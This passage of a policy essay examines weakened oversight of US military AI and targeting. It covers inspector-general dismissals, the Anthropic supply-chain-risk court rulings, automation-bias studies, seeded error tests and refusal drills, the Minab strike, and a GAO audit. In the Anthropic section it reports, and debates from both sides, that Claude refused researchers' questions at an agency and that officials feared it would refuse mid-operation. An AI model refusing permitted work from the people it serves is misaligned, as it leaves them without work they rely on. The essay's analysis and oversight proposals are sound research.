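In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Defense One reports that the commanders endorsed the plan. The plan would keep 35% of the programme, the share nine of the commanders had chosen more than a year earlier. According to Bowman, Hegseth had still not approved it at the end of August.

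If he does, the commanders will deserve much of the credit. They needed the specialists for their own operations, and they could say so with an authority that outside groups lacked. But the proposal came only after hundreds of civilian deaths in Yemen and Iran had led Congress to ask questions. The programme took more than two years to staff, so rebuilding it will also take time.

### Dismissing the inspectors general

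On 24 January 2025, four days after his second inauguration, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including Robert Storch at the Department of Defense. The emails cited "changing priorities." He had not given Congress the 30 days' notice and written reasons that a 2022 law requires.

The administration argued that a new president may choose his own officials and that Congress cannot constitutionally make him wait. There is a democratic case for this, because inspectors general exercise power inside the executive branch, which voters elect the president to run, and an inspector whom nobody could remove might abuse the post. But the law let the president remove any inspector general as long as he first explained his reasons to Congress.

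Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the officials. She reasoned that Trump could give notice and remove them again 30 days later.

At the Department of Defense, Storch's staff continued the evaluation of the civilian-harm programme, which his office had begun in October 2024, after he was dismissed. The 2022 law probably helped, because it generally limits acting inspectors general to senior people from the inspectors' own offices. Just Security notes that appointing a successor took nearly a year, and that the successor's earlier ties to the administration raised doubts about his independence.

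The evaluators had more trouble getting access and answers. Policy officials refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. The evaluators sent a draft to the department on 30 September 2025, five months before the war with Iran began. Colby replied in December that he saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The inspector general disagreed but could only mark the recommendation "unresolved" and ask again. The evaluation became public ten weeks into the war.

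Even then, the centre's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the document was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. That seems too harsh, since the evaluation found that the department might not be complying with a policy required by federal law. Published documents cannot show which inquiries the office chose not to open after its head lost his job.

### When testing becomes a risk

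The department's January 2026 AI strategy shows a different way to weaken a check. It lists testing, certification and permission to connect software to military networks among the obstacles to rapid adoption. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. Hegseth said the department now treats testing and similar barriers as operational risks.

Some of these barriers should be removed. A unit gains nothing by waiting a year for permission to run software that another service has already tested, and delay can get people killed. But the word "barrier" covers both a duplicate form and a test that would reveal a dangerous fault. Once a test is called a barrier, the person who wants to skip it no longer has to justify doing so, and the person who insists on it has to explain why they are adding risk.

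Hegseth turned this into procedure in a memorandum on defences against drones, which he signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days.

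Much of this is sensible. Every obstacle gets a named owner and a deadline, and the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. But neither account mentions a signed explanation for an approval. A busy official who is unsure about a system can approve it with no extra work, but must write to a task force to refuse it. Requiring a short signed reason for either decision would remove this bias towards approval, and investigators could later compare the reasons with the results.

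### The Anthropic dispute

The same strategy required the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and already supplied the department, refused to drop two limits that barred the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department said that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

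On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), such powers are traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers. They let the department bar its contractors from using a company's products in defence work, which goes well beyond ending the department's own contract. Anthropic challenged both designations, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) compares the rulings.

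| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction | Designation remains in force |

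The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In the judge's view, the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about how the government should use AI.

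On the same facts, the appeals court concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public statements played no part in the decision. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, but the majority found none and did not think the law required it.

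Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how much control the company had over Claude. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. That is true of practically any AI supplier, so the court's reasoning could apply to others that set conditions.

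Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. At the start of December, the company had won under one law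 and lost under the other, and the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its supply chain.

### Should a supplier be able to limit an elected government?

The government's best argument is that voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives. A missile maker does not decide where the armed forces may fire its missiles, and it would be strange if a software company could set such limits on its product. If each supplier wrote its own limits, the rules of war would depend on which company won the contract. A model could also refuse an instruction at a critical moment, when its users had counted on it to comply.

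The usual reply is that a company's refusal to sell is not a veto, because the government keeps the same powers and can buy from a competitor or build its own system. Supporters of the company add that the law does not yet adequately cover either disputed use. For example, a president can order the policy on autonomous weapons rewritten.

The government has the stronger case on who should set the limits. A supplier's terms are also a poor check by the standard used here, since the company depends on the institution for revenue and can change its terms whenever its interests change. But the company's case is stronger on what should follow a refusal. If the department feared that Claude would refuse to cooperate in combat, it could have stopped using Claude in combat. The appeals court accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available, but excluding the company from other contractors'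 defence work also shows every supplier that it may lose business if it objects. Software that scores an objector as an insider threat similarly discourages staff from objecting.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding by law whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Suppliers would then have less reason to set their own limits.

### Which protections would have held?

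A law requires the civilian-protection centre to exist, which is the protection reformers usually ask for. The law prevented outright abolition. The department asked Congress to repeal it, and Congress did not. The nine people who remained kept the training materials and expertise that a restored programme would need. But Colby told the inspector general that the department was complying because the centre still had full-time staff, a standard that two employees would meet. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the centre specific tasks.

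A stronger law would set a minimum number of posts and specify the work the people in them must produce. Commanders could supply that number, as Central Command did when it said it needed nine of its 16 specialists. The defence secretary could lower it by sending Congress the reasons 60 days in advance, so the department would not have to keep an outdated minimum.

*Fixed terms* would have done little for the centre, because the department could empty it without dismissing its head. They also might not have protected the inspectors general. A president who ignores a notice period can ignore a term too, and a court may again find the removal illegal without reversing it. The Supreme Court has also been widening the president's power to remove executive officials. It would be safer to use a body outside the executive, such as GAO, whose head serves a single 15-year term. When a president removes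 an inspector general, Congress could let GAO take over any open inquiry with the inspector general's right of access.

*A separate budget* would have helped only if the department could not redirect or withhold it. According to Just Security, Congress provided $11.6 million for civilian-harm work in fiscal 2026 under the label "conflict operations analysis", about 16% of the $72.8 million the department once estimated it needed. It is unclear whether the department spent the money on that work. The appropriation should list the posts it pays for. The centre's director, rather than the Army, should control the money and report the spending every quarter.

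*Automatic reports on empty posts* would have been faster than the existing annual report. Turse described the centre's report for fiscal 2025 as still unreleased on 20 July 2026, nearly ten months after that year ended. If the personnel system had notified Congress and the public whenever the number of filled posts at the centre stayed below 30 of 40 for 30 days, legislators would have had an official figure in 2025. That alone might not have changed much, because journalists had reported the centre's closure by June 2025 and the department had openly asked for the repeal.

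Requirements to give *written reasons* failed twice. Trump dismissed the inspectors general without giving Congress the reasons that the law requires. In the Anthropic case, the department skipped procedures that FASCSA required before it excluded the company, and the appeals court called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq. Both decisions stood. As with waivers for autonomous weapons, the law should make such a decision lapse unless officials give the required notice.

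The same principle could protect staff. If the number of staff reviewing targeting fell below the legal minimum, the department could keep using its current targeting software but could not introduce a new version until it had filled the empty posts. In an emergency, the defence secretary could sign a public 30-day waiver that named the empty posts and gave the reason. At present, a department that wants to move faster can gain by emptying its review offices, but under this rule the vacancies would delay its new software.

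The rule could delay an update that might have fixed a fault endangering troops or civilians, and the waiver is for such cases. A government could also fill the posts with people who never object. Congress could repeal the minimum, as it should be able to in a democracy, but its members would have to vote for the repeal in public, which nobody had to do when the civilian-harm programme lost most of its staff.

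## Testing whether a check still works

A fully staffed review office can approve everything it receives, and its paperwork will look the same as a careful office's. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and all of them are sound. A reviewer who studies each file and a reviewer who clicks through the list will both approve all 1,000, so the approval log doesn't show which of them would have rejected a bad target.

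A signature therefore doesn't show that the reviewer had control over the strike. To have control, the reviewer must have seen evidence that could count against the recommendation, had time to weigh it, felt free to refuse, and been able to stop the strike by refusing. People approved the strike at Minab. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an analyst noted changes to the building in 2019 and the military reviewed it again in the following years, but nobody updated the main targeting database. An auditor who only counted reviews would have counted those as successes. The 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described for Lavender would also have left complete paperwork.

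### How people treat a machine's advice

Some of the best-known military cases of misplaced trust in automation are more than 20 years old. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery tracked a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. They also found that training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

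People can also reject a machine's output when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this. The Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards the ship.

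In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without one missed 3%.

Kahn and colleagues say their study provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

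Each participant decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In each timed round, they gave an answer, then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, the survey described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. These three variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice. The main analysis used only AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

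| Result | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (automation bias) | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row understates the danger, because its totals include trials in which the advice was right. The last row covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI, but they still did so about one time in 12.

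The aversion figures are less reliable. According to the study, they count trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of rounds, would produce about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then appear to have rejected good advice. The automation-bias figures don't have this problem, because they count only people who changed their answers.

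The study can't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, they took the survey three years after the public did, and they already knew more about AI. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, although the adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores. No lives depended on the answers, and the design could not measure the kind of error Skitka studied, which people make when the machine gives no warning.

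The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public changed their answers about as often in both cases. The cadets' behaviour is sensible if the description is accurate, but a force that calls a poorly tested system proven will mislead its best-trained users the most.

### Planting known errors

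A *seeded error test* puts known mistakes among real recommendations to see how many of them reviewers catch. In a similar test of airport security in 2015, undercover US government testers reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners were finding several real guns a day at the time, but that count didn't show how many they missed.

For targeting software, an outside oversight body's sampling team could base the planted mistakes on errors the force has actually made. It would spread them through the normal queue over several weeks without telling reviewers which files contain them. Each planted file needs a hidden marker that stops it from going forward to a weapon, and someone on duty who can withdraw it. A commander may reasonably consider the test too dangerous in a live operation even with these safeguards. The team could then use a copy of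 the system and last month's recommendations, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder than usual.

If the team plants 60 mistakes and reviewers catch 24, the catch rate is 40%. A different 60 would have given a somewhat different result, so the figure needs a margin:

standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 60) = 0.063

95% interval = 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or about 28% to 52%

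The reviewers are therefore missing between half and nearly three quarters of such mistakes. If they catch 30 of 60 in the next test, the catch rate rises to 50%, but the interval for the change runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 28, so the commander cannot yet claim an improvement. Planting 240 mistakes in each test would halve the margin of error on each result.

The average can also hide the most dangerous weakness, so the team should report each kind of mistake separately.

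| Planted mistake (invented numbers) | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinates do not match the description | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| A newer image in the file contradicts the description | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Only a source outside the file reveals the mistake | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The Minab entry belongs in the last row. With only 20 mistakes of each kind, the margins of error are wide, and a result of 2 in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 32%. But the gap between the first and last rows is far too large to be due to chance. It suggests that these reviewers read their files fairly well but hardly ever look beyond them, so giving them more time with the same file would help little.

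The catch rate can also be used to estimate roughly how many real mistakes got through, a method the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed around 1970. If the same reviewers found 8 real mistakes during the test and catch 40%, there were probably about 8 ÷ 0.40 = 20, of which they missed 12. The ends of the interval for the catch rate give totals of 15 and 29. The estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may well be harder.

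A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 60 planted mistakes, so the team also has to count how many sound recommendations the reviewers reject. The planted mistakes should also be rare, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. A test with a mistake in every tenth file would keep reviewers alert and make them look better than they are. In a system that recommends 10,000 targets a month, 60 planted mistakes would be 0.6%, which is closer to normal conditions.

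### Counting objections and answers

A force can count objections continuously between seeded tests, which it can run only occasionally. It should publish, or at least report to the oversight body, how many objections staff make per 1,000 recommendations, how many of those change a decision, and how long each takes to get an answer.

Staff may raise few objections because the decisions are good or because they are afraid to object. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied hospital teams and expected the better-led ones to make fewer mistakes with medicines, but they recorded more. Her explanation was that people on those teams were more willing to report mistakes. A targeting staff could likewise record more objections because its members are more willing to raise them.

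Seeded tests help to separate the possibilities, especially if operators also record a brief private judgment on every recommendation.

| Result of the seeded test | What few formal objections probably mean |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most mistakes and object formally | Most real recommendations are sound |
| Reviewers mark mistakes privately but do not object | They are afraid, or think objecting is pointless |
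| Reviewers miss most mistakes | They are not looking, or cannot see the evidence |

Suppose operators privately mark 90 of a month's 10,000 recommendations "unsure" or "disagree", but formally object to only three. Leaders who see only those three objections may conclude that the system works well. Confidential interviews with operators would be more useful if they covered the 87 recommendations that operators doubted but did not formally object to.

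Response times can mislead in a similar way, because they leave out objections that nobody answered. If an office answered 15 of 20 objections within a day and never answered the other five, a chart of its response times would make it look prompt. The chart should also show the five unanswered objections and the number of answers that arrived after the strike.

Leaders should not turn any of these figures into a quota, because staff who have to produce ten objections a month will raise trivial ones to reach that number. But leaders should look for an explanation if hundreds of objections change no decisions, or if objections change decisions so often that the developers should be fixing the software instead.

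### A drill in which the check says no

Everyday records rarely show what happens when a check refuses something that a commander badly wants. The organisers of an exercise can create that situation. They privately ask a legal adviser, a diplomat or the second intelligence service to refuse one plan and supply a plausible reason. Observers then follow the refused plan through the system and record:

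- whether the software submits the same target again under a new number, or breaks the action into smaller steps that need no approval
- whether a request counts as approved when its time limit runs out
- whether staff take the plan to a more agreeable reviewer, or relabel a fixed site as a mobile target so that the emergency rule applies
- whether the refusal reaches the person who makes the final decision

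If the procedure allows overrides, a commander who openly overrides the refusal and signs a statement explaining why has followed it. The drill fails if the plan goes ahead without anyone having to override a refusal.

The observers can't work for the command being tested. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American war game, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up the role in protest. They had a practical reason, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise later stages. But the changes made it much harder for their superiors to learn anything unwelcome from the exercise.

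A few successful drills prove little. Staff who would bypass a refusal 45% of the time would still respect it in five drills in a row about once in 20 tries (0.55⁵ = 0.05). Engineers can test the software alone by simulating thousands of refusals, and should repeat the test after every update. Testing people takes more resources, and they learn to recognise a drill, so organisers should vary who refuses and when.

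### Comparing official findings with outside evidence

All of these tests use the force's own records and staff, so they miss any death that the force never noticed. Survivors, local journalists and monitoring groups may know about such deaths. An investigator can list every incident reported by the force and by these outside sources, match the two lists by date and place, and then look closely at incidents that appear on only one.

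Comparing official counts of civilian deaths with outside investigations has changed the official counts before. By June 2018, the US-led coalition had admitted to 23 civilian deaths in the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria. That month Amnesty International published an investigation based on visits to the city, and within two months the coalition admitted to 77 more. In 2019 Amnesty and the monitoring group Airwars put the total above 1,600, while the coalition had accepted 159.

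US forces bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen from 15 March to 6 May 2025. In late April, Central Command said it had struck more than 800 targets and killed hundreds of Houthi fighters, but it gave no number for civilians. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the campaign, and the Yemen Data Project, another monitoring group, counted at least 238.

The lack of an official count should not be treated as a count of zero. But the two outside counts are not fully independent, since both rely partly on local media and on officials in Houthi territory, who control access to many sites and have a reason to describe dead fighters as civilians. The military has strike logs and video that the monitors lack, while the monitors can learn who was inside a building. In a useful reply, the military would go through the monitors' incidents one by one and state whether US forces struck that place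 on that day, what investigators examined, and why they accepted or rejected the claim. Nobody can check a general statement that the military takes such reports seriously.

### The evidence on Minab

Satellite images show that the school hit in the Minab strike was separate from the base. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, although some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the US was responsible.

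Most reports count at least 123 children killed. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports that in early April Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. The others were 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The difference of three may not be an error, since a count of all children can include some who were not pupils.

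The causes are less certain. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI, but the department has not published those findings. The claim about AI, which some headlines overstate, is that some staff expected Maven to catch old or conflicting records, and that the software shortened the work in which a person might have caught them. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. The wrong entry was years old, so the strike could have happened without AI. If investigators released logs of what staff saw on their screens about the record's age and how long they spent on it, those logs could show how much difference the software made.

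Most of the articles repeat one Bloomberg investigation, so their number adds little to the evidence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* credits very similar findings to the Washington Post, which could be a second confirmation or the same report credited to a different newspaper. The United Nations investigators' finding that the strike was an indiscriminate attack is more independent. But their standard of proof, reasonable grounds to believe, is lower than a criminal court's, and their report is not binding. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing and that only Iran had committed war crimes.

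The Jerusalem Post reports that the Pentagon's investigators interviewed service members who took part in the Iran school strike. In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The department officially said that the investigation was continuing and that it had no updates. It is not publicly clear whether the department has since set a release date.

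The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. But the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, so it could put off the House deadline. Counting from the date of the strike would prevent that. After 180 days, for example, the Pentagon would have to hand over whatever it had found, with a list of the questions still open.

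### The audit of October 2026

Someone has to be responsible for these tests before a force can run them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the congressional audit of ten military AI projects published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the Department of Defense applies its own principles for "responsible AI." Those principles include six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which call for measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the department had signalled that staff should apply the tenets, but that the tenets do not have the force of a department instruction.

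Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most had at least begun to apply the tenets. The table combines the survey answers with figures on the department's programme.

| Finding | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that had identified operational risks | 6 of 10 | Survey |
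| Projects with requirements not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 | Survey |
| Officials who did not know if monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 | Survey |
| Responsible AI posts filled in February 2026 | 3 of 10 | Full count |
| Planned responsible-AI efforts incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 | Full count |

The survey shows that these gaps exist in real projects, but not how common they are. The ten projects are less than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that the department reported in February, and auditors didn't choose the ten at random. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. Officials were also reporting on their own projects, some of which were at an early stage.

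The wording of one result is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said *no* requirements matched the tenets, which is a stronger claim than saying the requirements were not aligned. The six teams that had identified risks may be the ones that checked properly. As with objections, the teams that reported none could have safer projects or could have looked less hard.

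The full counts, which have no sampling error, are the more worrying part of the audit. The office that supports responsible AI across the whole department had three of its ten posts filled. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and four parts of the department said more cooperation could have eased problems they had in that period. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

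The standard is also changing. GAO notes that under the January 2026 strategy, responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A project could meet that description without having any plan to monitor its software for errors.

A follow-up audit could be more informative with modest effort. Auditors could estimate each share to within about 10 percentage points from a random sample of 80 of the 378 uses. For the uses that support targeting, they could ask for the dates and results of the last seeded error test and the last refusal drill. A team that had never run either would have to say so, and it would be harder to keep that answer vague than an answer about whether its requirements align with a tenet.
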